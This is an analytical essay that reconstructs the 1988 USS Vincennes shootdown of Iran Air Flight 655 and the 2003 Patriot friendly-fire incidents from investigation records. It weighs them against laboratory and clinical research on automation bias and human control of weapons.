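# The USS Vincennes shootdown as evidence about automation bias and meaningful human control

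## The shootdown, the Aegis system and the surviving record

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a computerised combat system that the Navy had hardly used in battle before. Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly from take-off, recording a civilian-type transponder code and a steady climb.

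That mismatch between the computers' data and the crew's beliefs has made the case a standard example in writing about humans and machines. Some of that writing is about automation bias (giving an automated output more weight than it deserves), and some is about meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how far people must be involved when a weapon is used. Writers cite the same seven minutes as evidence for contradictory claims, so the facts should come first.

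The main source for events inside the ship is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It is usually called the Fogarty report, after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry and signed its findings on 28 July 1988.

### The ship, its people and Aegis

Aegis joins a ship's radar, computers, displays and missile control. When the ship's SPY-1A radar detected an object, the computers opened a numbered track, a running record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. Other equipment sent identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Mode II codes are military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. A radio data link called Link 11 automatically exchanged tracks with other ships and aircraft.

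The crew fought the ship from the combat information center, where four displays, 42 inches square, gave the captain and his senior officers a shared tactical map. An operator could attach a short label such as "F-14" to any track, but the map could not show altitude in real time. To see an aircraft's altitude, someone had to select its track at a console and look at the character read-out, a small text display that also gave speed, IFF codes and other data. Once the crew ordered an engagement, Aegis also guided the missiles, using a fire-control radar to illuminate the target in the last seconds of flight.

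Aegis did not determine what kind of aircraft it was tracking. In his endorsement of the Fogarty report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked" and that this decision remained a matter for human judgment. The ship's radar operators could not judge the size of a contact, whatever angle they saw it from. People put the F-14 label on the track, so it is wrong to say that Aegis mistook an airliner for a fighter.

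The computers could apply some rules automatically. One rule would have labelled a track "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, but no Airbus flies that high or that fast. Other rules would alert operators to inbound aircraft at 45 to 55 nautical miles and again at 15 to 30. According to the Fogarty report, no target triggered an alert during the engagement. This is odd, because Flight 655 flew inbound through the entire inner band. The report does not explain this, and censors blacked out parts of the same passage, so the rule may have had further conditions.

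Captain Will Rogers commanded the Vincennes. To his left sat the force anti-air warfare coordinator, call sign "Golf Whiskey", who advised him on air threats and handled the radio link to the admiral's staff. The tactical action officer directed the surface battle. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the post, sat at the ship's own air-warfare console and worked the launch controls. Two petty officers supplied most of the disputed information. The identification supervisor reported the military IFF code, and the tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. Rear Admiral Anthony Less commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain. The frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft.

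### The seven minutes

Iran Air had scheduled Flight 655 for 09:50 local time. It took off at 10:17 (0647Z in the Greenwich time the investigators used) from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. By then the Vincennes had been firing on Iranian gunboats for four minutes. The airfield's tower gave the pilot Mode III code 6760 and cleared him to climb to 14,000 feet along Amber 59, an airway 20 nautical miles wide at that point.

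At 0647Z, the radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, over the runway at 900 feet. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as a standing order required for every track from Iran. Several of the crew later remembered hearing talk of F-14s this early and believed it came from the compartment where specialists monitored foreign signals. The man on watch there denied reporting an F-14. Fogarty thought the first alert probably did come from there. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report before Crowe did, would not commit himself.

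At 0648Z the aircraft's track number changed. The Vincennes had called it 4474 and the Sides had called it 4131. The computers matched the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship on the data link gave the old number, 4474, to a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 miles or more to the south-east. Meanwhile, the identification supervisor checked the commercial schedule at his console. A message the task force circulated on 28 June listed Flight 655 for 09:50 on Sundays. It was a Sunday, and the flight was 27 minutes late.

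Between 0649Z and 0650Z, the Vincennes began warning the aircraft by radio, first on the military distress frequency and then on the international one. Five of the eventual nine warnings went out on the military frequency, although the task force had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. The other four went out on the international frequency, the last of them from the Sides. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to that frequency either, because he was busy with the climb and with two control centres.

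The warnings are also useful evidence because they quoted the aircraft's altitude and tape recorders captured them. They gave altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, each of which agreed with the Aegis data. When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, someone on the Vincennes was still reading a correct and rising altitude over the radio.

At about 0650Z the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and Aegis never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner's track. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply. An operator nevertheless tagged the track "F-14" on the large-screen display, and the force anti-air warfare coordinator reported an inbound F-14 to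 Less's staff at 32 nautical miles. In the same minute a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The ship turned sharply at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles.

At 0651Z, with the aircraft at 28 nautical miles, the force anti-air warfare coordinator told Admiral Less's staff that the ship intended to fire when it reached 20 unless it turned away. The admiral agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not check the identification himself. At about this time, an officer in the combat information center who had watched the altitude rise slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

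At 0652Z the aircraft crossed the 20-mile line at about 10,000 feet, and Rogers held his fire. According to Crist's endorsement, he did so because the ship's receivers had picked up no radar emissions to support the identification as a fighter. Rogers instead ordered a fire-control radar trained on the aircraft. A fighter pilot might have noticed the radar, but airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect it.

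At 0653Z the aircraft was 16 nautical miles away at 11,230 feet, flying at 371 knots. The captain of the Sides noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that the aircraft was no threat because of its path relative to his own ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. On the Vincennes, Rogers received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. After that he heard that it was descending. The tactical information coordinator was using every gap on the internal voice circuit to update the range and altitude, and some said he was yelling by the end. The force anti-air warfare coordinator passed the reported descent on to Rogers as fact, by Crist's account without checking his own character read-out.

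**0654Z.** The minute began with the aircraft at 12 nautical miles and 12,370 feet. At 06:54:05Z Rogers turned the firing key.

After the key was turned, the crew still had to complete other steps to launch the missiles. The officer at the air-warfare console had been pressing buttons in the wrong order, and the system had repeatedly prompted him to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after the key turned. The missile system supervisor then asked him to confirm the order aloud, and pressed the button authorising fire at 06:54:19Z. The first missile left at 06:54:22Z and the next one second later, when the aircraft was 10 nautical miles away at 12,950 feet. The first hit at 06:54:43Z, 8 nautical miles from the ship. Flight 655 was at 13,500 feet and still climbing, well inside its airway and a little over three miles from the centre line. Within the previous minute or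 so, the pilot had made a routine position report to Bandar Abbas, passing 12,000 feet.

The calls of "descending" are harder to time than anything else in this sequence. Crowe placed the first of them 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. But the tactical information coordinator recalled no change of altitude between 15 and 11 nautical miles, and said that he reported a decline at 11, possibly at 10, and at 9. At the recorded closing speed, the aircraft reached 11 nautical miles a few seconds after the key was turned. If his ranges were exact, his calls came too late to have influenced Rogers. The ranges are probably inexact, since they are round numbers remembered from a noisy room, and the force anti-air warfare coordinator remembered hearing continuous reports of falling altitude before the shot.

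### What the ship reported afterwards

At 0719Z the Vincennes reported by radio that it had shot down an F-14. Its written report, which followed at 1630Z, still described a fighter, although Less's headquarters had noted nearly two hours earlier that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai. The table compares the written report's figures with the data on the ship's tapes.

| | Ship's written report | Ship's recorded data |
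|---|---|---|
| Identity | F-14 | Type not recorded; the aircraft was an Airbus A300 |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 at intercept |
| Vertical movement | Descending | Climbing from take-off to intercept |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots at launch, 383 at intercept |
| Course | 185 degrees | About 210 degrees |
| IFF | Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 | Mode III 6760 only |

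The errors in that column came from more than one mistake. The altitude is the most serious error apart from the F-14 label, and it was widely shared. The identification supervisor remembered 7,800 feet and 445 knots from about a minute before launch. The petty officer sending warnings on the international frequency remembered 7,800 feet and 450 knots. Another operator remembered 7,800 feet at 10 nautical miles and told the inquiry he could not get the figure out of his mind.

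Fogarty offered an explanation for one such memory, the air control supervisor's recollection of 7,800 feet at a range of 6 nautical miles. The wrecked aircraft fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, and the supervisor had apparently read the figure then. The tapes support this, showing 8,300 feet at 06:55:14Z and 6,500 feet ten seconds later. The explanation works well for a memory formed after the hit, and it could account for some of the others if people unknowingly remembered the figure as coming earlier than it did. It cannot explain why anyone called out a descent before the launch. The aircraft had also climbed through 7,800 feet earlier, somewhere between 29 and 25 nautical miles away. The investigators did not explain the 445 knots.

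### The evidence and its gaps

The tapes are the strongest evidence, and they leave no serious doubt about the aircraft's flight path. They hold data from the radar, the command computers and the weapons control computers. A courier took them to the Naval Surface Warfare Center at Dahlgren, Virginia, where analysts copied all the data except less than one per cent of one non-critical tape. The head of the centre's Aegis office said the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with. No other ship supplied tapes, but witnesses from the Sides independently described a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code in the 6700s.

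The record of what people saw, said and heard is much less reliable. The Fogarty report merges tape data and recollection into one chronology, underlines the entries that come from the tapes, and notes that some of the other times are estimates. Interviews began on 6 July, three days after the shootdown. The ship recorded several voice circuits, including the radio warnings, but the list of recorded circuits does not include the internal command circuit on which the tactical information coordinator made his reports (number 15, or at times 16 because 15 kept degrading). His calls of "descending" seem to survive only in testimony. The memories differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the men unconsciously fitted the data to a story they already believed.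 This was an expert opinion formed afterwards, and nobody could test it.

The most damaging gap in the record is in the display data. For most consoles, the analysts could reconstruct the information available on the character read-out and every button press, including how often a petty officer pressed a button to request a radar. They could not extract any data from the part of Aegis that served the command displays, so the console actions of the captain, the force anti-air warfare coordinator and the tactical action officer are unknown. As a result, the investigators did not know which track the captain's chief adviser on air threats had selected when he told Rogers that the aircraft was descending.

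This weakens some confident statements in the endorsements. Crist wrote that a quick look at the read-out in front of the force anti-air warfare coordinator would have shown the altitude increasing. That is true if the coordinator had track 4131 selected or took a moment to select it, but no recording shows whether he did. Crist also wrote that Rogers kept his own console on the gunboats throughout. This is plausible and agrees with the rest of the testimony, but only testimony supports it.

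The investigators also lacked the airliner's flight recorders, the wreckage and an official passenger list, which only Iran could have provided. Fogarty served on the staff of Crist, whose command was responsible for the operation. This connection is a reason for some caution about the findings on blame, but not for distrusting the tape data.

The reviewing officers also disagreed with one another, though some of their differences are small. Fogarty counted seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to intercept, while Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision, which came 38 seconds before intercept. Crist seems to have started counting at exactly 0647Z. He also put the aircraft at nine nautical miles when Rogers decided, though on the tapes it was between 11 and 12 when the key turned. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds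 between first learning of a possible threat and deciding. Crist said four minutes, but thought Rogers had less than one for the real decision.

Crist and Crowe differed more seriously over the false descent. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report determined the outcome, given how much else pointed to a threat and how little time remained. The evidence does not show who was right. Rogers testified that altitude was one item among many, but he had a strong personal stake in that answer.

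Even the text of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is incomplete in both released versions. The fuller version blacks out most of the crew's names and some of the rules in the ship's computers. The other removes much more. Its findings omit the seconds at which the key was turned and the missiles launched, although Crowe's endorsement in the same release gives 06:54:05Z for the firing order. This version also omits nearly all of the rules of engagement, the entry explaining how the computers matched the two track numbers, the mistaken button presses at the air-warfare console, and the finding that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters.

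The more heavily censored version, however, includes a recommendation that the fuller one withholds, Fogarty's advice to take no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Crist overruled him and issued a letter of censure to the force anti-air warfare coordinator for failing to make sure that his information was accurate. Crowe advised against the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on 19 August. Someone who reads only the fuller version learns that Crist rejected a recommendation but not what it was, so an argument based on "the official report" may depend on which version the writer had.

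Writers who cite the case interpret this record in four conflicting ways. Some argue that the crew trusted the machine too much, giving undue weight to a stray electronic code and a hostile label on a screen. Others argue that the crew trusted it too little, because the officers acted on spoken reports even though Aegis held the right code and altitude. A third group blames the displays, which did not show altitude on the shared map and made it easy to attribute one aircraft's signal to another. A fourth sees Rogers as a nominal check, because his approval was required but he had too little time and independent information to catch the mistake.

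## What automation bias is, and a shootdown that shows it

People who say the Vincennes crew trusted the machine too much are claiming that the crew showed automation bias. The term is used loosely, sometimes for any accident involving a computer, so it needs a definition narrow enough to exclude some of those accidents.

An operator can give too much weight to an automated label, warning or recommendation, and may also take the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier and others, separates two kinds of error that follow from this. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, an air-defence operator might fire at an airliner because the computer has labelled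 it a missile. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a real missile that set off no alert.

Complacency is one of several things that look like automation bias. A complacent operator stops watching the instruments because the system has worked well for so long. Complacency often leads to automation bias, but an alert operator can be biased too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the subject, calls the bias "weak" when users follow the system without checking easily available contrary evidence, and "strong" when they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. Only the weak form resembles complacency.

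Relying on a system that is usually right is not a bias either. Nobody can check everything, and a person who sensibly follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes make a mistake by following it. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on what the person could have known about the system's record, what other evidence was available, and how much harm a mistake in either direction would have done. A bad outcome alone does not show that it was unreasonable.

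Automation bias also differs from trust in colleagues. An officer who believes a shipmate's report that an aircraft is descending is trusting a person. The shipmate may have read the altitude from a screen, but the officer has only the report, which can be wrong when the screen is right. This distinction matters to much of the Vincennes case because most information in a ship's combat information center reaches the captain by voice.

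### The first experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of the idea in 1999. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. Each had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watch a set of gauges for readings in the red. Over eight trials of just over eight minutes each, 100 events required a response. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

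The aid gave no alert on six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, where the gauges or the map contradicted it. The aided students followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six. Of the 39 whose results Skitka analysed, nine followed it every time and one never did.

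The aided group missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which means it got about 59 per cent right, but the paper's discussion gives 65 per cent. The statistical test behind the 2.44 seems to cover only 64 of the students, which may explain the difference. On either figure, the aided group did far worse than the unaided group, which got 97 per cent of those events right.

The aid still improved performance overall. Across all 100 events, the students who had it averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for those without it. The aided students deferred to the machine even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94. The students who made the most errors tended to be those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

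A second experiment tested whether adding a second person would reduce errors, which matters for any weapon that a team operates. Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, with the co-pilot sharing the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand did reduce errors of commission, to an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it didn't reduce errors of omission. A companion study with professional pilots also found the bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

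The participants were mostly students earning course credit, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. They also had a set of instruments that everyone knew to be perfect, which no control room has, so the experimenters could count an error every time a participant followed a wrong instruction. Outside the laboratory, the other evidence is fallible too, and someone has to judge how much weight each source deserved.

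### What later research has confirmed and qualified

Later experiments have repeatedly found errors of commission, including among professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it. Because the experimenters had invented the AI and its errors, these figures do not measure how often a real product misleads radiologists.

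Explaining the machine's reasoning has proved a weak remedy for automation bias. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Romeo and Conti's review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. People defer less to wrong advice when they put more effort into checking it, but it is hard to get them to make that effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI.

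Other work has narrowed the claim. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though its groups of positive studies add up to ten. Five of the positive studies used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their own job, as they did in all four negative studies. The mammogram results show that experts can still be badly misled at a familiar task, but error rates from students or online workers shouldn't be applied directly to a trained crew. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment at West Point, found cadets less prone than the general public to follow wrong advice.

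A recent hospital trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring about routine use, but the comparison did not single out cases in which the chatbot was wrong, which are the only cases that can reveal an error of commission.

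A short decision time is not in itself evidence of automation bias in a shootdown. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that earlier findings conflict on how time pressure affects reliance on automation, and that the effect may depend on the task.

### What a real incident must show

In an experiment, the designers know when the machine was wrong and what else the participants could see. After an accident, someone has to establish both. To count as a case of automation bias, an incident has to meet four conditions:

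1. The system gave a wrong output, or failed to flag something that it should have flagged.
2. The person relied on that output or that silence, and did not act mainly for some other reason.
3. Better evidence was available to that person at the time.
4. The reliance was excessive, given what the person could know about the system and the costs of acting and of waiting.

If the system was right and somebody misread it, the incident does not meet the first condition and needs another explanation. The third condition is easy to overlook because an inquiry gathers evidence from every source and presents it together, while the operator had one screen and one radio. The fourth is hard to judge without hindsight, because a reader who knows that the target was friendly will find almost any trust in the machine excessive.

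### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Writers on automation bias often cite Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system. It is a better example than Aegis in one respect, because Patriot's computers classify targets by type, using their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answer an identification query. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

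During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died.

Most of what is public about the Tornado shootdown comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the profile that Patriot's software used for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar. The Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile struck the aircraft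 at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator.

The first condition is clearly met, because the board blamed the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when they should have been tailored to the threat from Iraq. The second is also met, because the crew had no other reason to think a missile was coming, although the missing reply must have strengthened their belief.

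The case is harder to judge on the third condition. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show, so it could not answer the encrypted query known as Mode 4. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. A fuller picture of the airspace existed, but the crew did not have it. The board thought it would probably have led them to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

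The board judged that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting a little longer would probably have given the crew better evidence, but it was frightening because, if the missile was real, their own battery was the target. The trade publication FlightGlobal added that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the same battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

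That success may have misled them about how far to trust the display. Patriot's good record in the war was against ballistic missiles. The Tornado was the only target that an American battery fired on as an anti-radiation missile, so the part of the software that identified such missiles had no successes in the war.

The second case was the shootdown of a Navy F/A-18. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led its study of the shootdowns, described it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby to prevent it from firing. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare.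 But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the Navy jet instead.

This case does not fully fit the definition. The output was wrong, and the director took it seriously enough to prepare for a shot, but on Hawley's account nobody decided to fire because of it. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do in that mode. Either mistake would be confusion about the state of the machine rather than belief in its label.

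Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so there was one later chance for human judgment. An Army board of inquiry held that there was enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted. The public record does not include what evidence the director had in those seconds, so it cannot settle the disagreement. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings.

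### What the investigations concluded

The inquiries emphasized different causes. The US Central Command investigation, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the failure of its transponder and found no negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, Patriot's classification criteria and rules of engagement, the missing identification codes, the routes set for returning aircraft, and the crew's training.

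A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that Patriot batteries were often cut off from the wider air picture. It also judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation was a poor match for the war. Automatic operation made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile.

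That ratio affects how much trust a label deserves. As a hypothetical example, if the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile labels would have been wrong. A classifier can therefore make very few mistakes per aircraft while its missile labels still deserve a great deal of suspicion. The people who wrote the procedures had years to work this out, which operators could hardly have done in a minute at the console.

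The task force also cautioned that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes of failure. Its full report and the Army board's reports are classified, so outside readers depend on summaries and on the few people who have seen more.

### Whether training and doctrine explain the reliance

Hawley is one of those people, and applied the term "automation bias" directly to the Patriot operators. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, also warned against blaming them too much. By this account, their reliance on automation had been building for two decades. The designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out whether people could do it. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified targets. The Army did not fully fix the problem, and its training did not cover the warnings. Crews practised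 what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and inexperienced soldiers often filled the key posts.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Confidence in that mode grew after the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default. They treat Patriot as an example of an organisation building automation bias into its own procedures. The British board made a similar point about the crew, who had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army conceded that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to track other aircraft decline (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*,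 Government Executive, 2003).

It is therefore hard to say that the Patriot crew were biased in the sense that the laboratory work supports. Skitka's students followed the aid even though they knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges could not. The Patriot crew had learned close to the opposite about their system, and they had no perfect gauge to check. Given what they knew, believing the symbol was not obviously unreasonable. The Army as an institution had much better grounds for doubt, because its own tests had exposed the misclassifications. It meets the fourth condition, since it gave the software more weight than it deserved. The public evidence is too thin to say confidently whether the people at the console did the same.

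The word "bias" is somewhat misleading because it suggests a flaw in one person's thinking. A crew can give a system's output too much weight because of an instinct, a drill or an order, and any of these can lead them to fire on a friendly target. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Retraining a careless operator would have done little to help the next crew, who would have had the same software and instructions.

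Hawley's account should carry weight, although he had some stake in seeing the shootdowns as the predictable result of ignoring his own warning, which he gave the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about the automatic mode. The argument does not depend on him alone, because the British board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

Events after the war leave the question of individual bias partly open. The Army began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. People may lean on such systems even after a warning, as Skitka's students did, but it is equally possible that the training was still too short, which was Hawley's view. Telling these explanations apart would require a case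 in which a crew knew how often the software erred, had better evidence in front of them, and fired anyway, and neither shootdown in 2003 was such a case.

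## Whether the crew trusted the machine too much

Patriot's software labelled a British jet as a missile, and the crew at the console believed the label. The Vincennes shootdown was an earlier accident of the same kind only if Aegis also produced a wrong output that the crew believed despite having better evidence. The best-known version of this comparison cites such an output, but the ship's records contradict that claim.

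### Who makes the argument

*In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009), an essay written around the book *Wired for War*, stated that Aegis registered the airliner with an icon that made it look like an Iranian F-14, and hence an "Assumed Enemy". According to Singer, the "hard data" contradicted this, but the crew "trusted what the computer was telling them more", and none of the 18 people on the command crew was willing to "challenge the computer's wisdom". Singer added that the Vincennes was the only ship that could fire without asking senior officers, because the Navy had more confidence in Aegis than in a ship without it. The essay gives no source for any of these claims.

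The claim became stronger in the retelling. In *Out of the Loop*, Harris (2012) quoted almost the same sentences from *Wired for War* and introduced them by saying that Aegis "mistook" the airliner for a fighter. Singer's essay described Aegis as designed for battles against Soviet bombers over the open North Atlantic, but Harris wrote that engineers had programmed it "to identify large Soviet bombers", which would make it a classifier like Patriot. Harris also wrote that the crew "could tell" the aircraft was civilian, where Singer had written only that the data pointed to that. A reader who knew only Harris's version would think that the crew had recognised an airliner and fired because the computer identified it as a fighter.

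Mary Cummings, who writes on automation bias in weapons and other systems, instead blamed the shootdown on a badly designed interface that did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. Her 2006 paper, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, bases this on two secondary works, van den Hoven (1994) and Lerner (1989), and not on the Fogarty report. When she defines automation bias, her example is Skitka's flight-simulator experiment. Only one sentence connects the Vincennes with over-trust, grouping the ship with Patriot as a case in which automated "solutions and recommendations" can mislead operators. The paper also describes the airliner as climbing "away from the ship", when it was climbing towards it. This error is serious because the steady approach was one of the main reasons for the crew's alarm.

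Kahn and colleagues used Patriot to illustrate automation bias and chose the Navy's handling of Aegis as the contrasting case. In their view, the Navy had worked against the bias but could still have accidents when its people were under stress.

### The argument step by step

Singer's version depends on four claims:

1. Aegis classified the airliner as hostile.
2. The crew had better data, which showed that it was a civilian aircraft.
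3. They believed the classification over the data.
4. They fired because they believed it.

These claims have a problem even before anyone checks them against the record. The aircraft's course, speed, altitude and recorded transponder code all reached the crew through Aegis, so the "hard data" came from "the computer", and the crew can't simply have trusted one over the other. At most, they trusted a label on one Aegis display over the numbers that other Aegis displays could show them. The argument therefore depends heavily on where the label came from.

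### What Aegis did automatically

The US Department of Defense investigation lists the rules running in the ship's computers on 3 July. One could mark an aircraft "assumed enemy" without operator input, but it applied only to unidentified tracks at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. Flight 655 reached roughly a quarter of that height and a third of that speed.

Censors removed parts of the list, so the computers may have held another identification rule that the public cannot see. The events can be explained without one. An operator labeled the aircraft an assumed enemy because it had taken off from Iran, following the standing order on such tracks. About three minutes later, someone else tagged it as an F-14. Singer's account reverses the order of these labels.

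The alert rules do not support the argument either. None of them was triggered, so a crew waiting for the computer to identify threats would have had no prompt to act. The lack of an alert did not mean that the aircraft was harmless, however, because an alert would not have indicated its type or intentions.

Under another rule, Aegis automatically sent identification queries to the tracks around the ship every minute, including queries in the military Mode II and in the Mode III that airliners use. It therefore had several chances to record a military code from Flight 655. The tapes contain none, which is evidence that the aircraft was civilian.

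One entry in the chronology does look like an automatic judgment against the aircraft. At 0648Z, according to the tapes, the ship's system designated the track "tactically significant". The Fogarty report does not explain what the phrase meant, what the system did as a result, or whether an operator had triggered it. It may only have been a way of deciding which tracks to keep in view. The designation would support Singer's side if someone had noticed it and taken it as a warning, but there is no evidence that anyone did, and no witness in the published findings mentions noticing it.

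The air-warfare console displayed prompts to select a weapon because an officer was already trying to engage. Singer's phrase "They authorized it to fire" wrongly implies that Aegis requested permission to shoot. The record contains no recommendation from the system to attack Flight 655.

### Whether the data showed an airliner

Singer and Harris also overstate how much the crew could have learned from the numbers. Crowe wrote that none of the sensor data clearly ruled out an F-14, and he was right about most of it.

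Flight 655's speed did little to identify it, because it fitted either an Airbus or an F-14 on patrol. The flight was doing between 350 and 385 knots for the last three minutes of its approach. According to the Fogarty report, an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, while Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400. Observers had seen the F-14s reach 500 or more only in intercepts. Flight 655's position in an airway was also weak evidence that it was an airliner, since airways covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters and Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed them.

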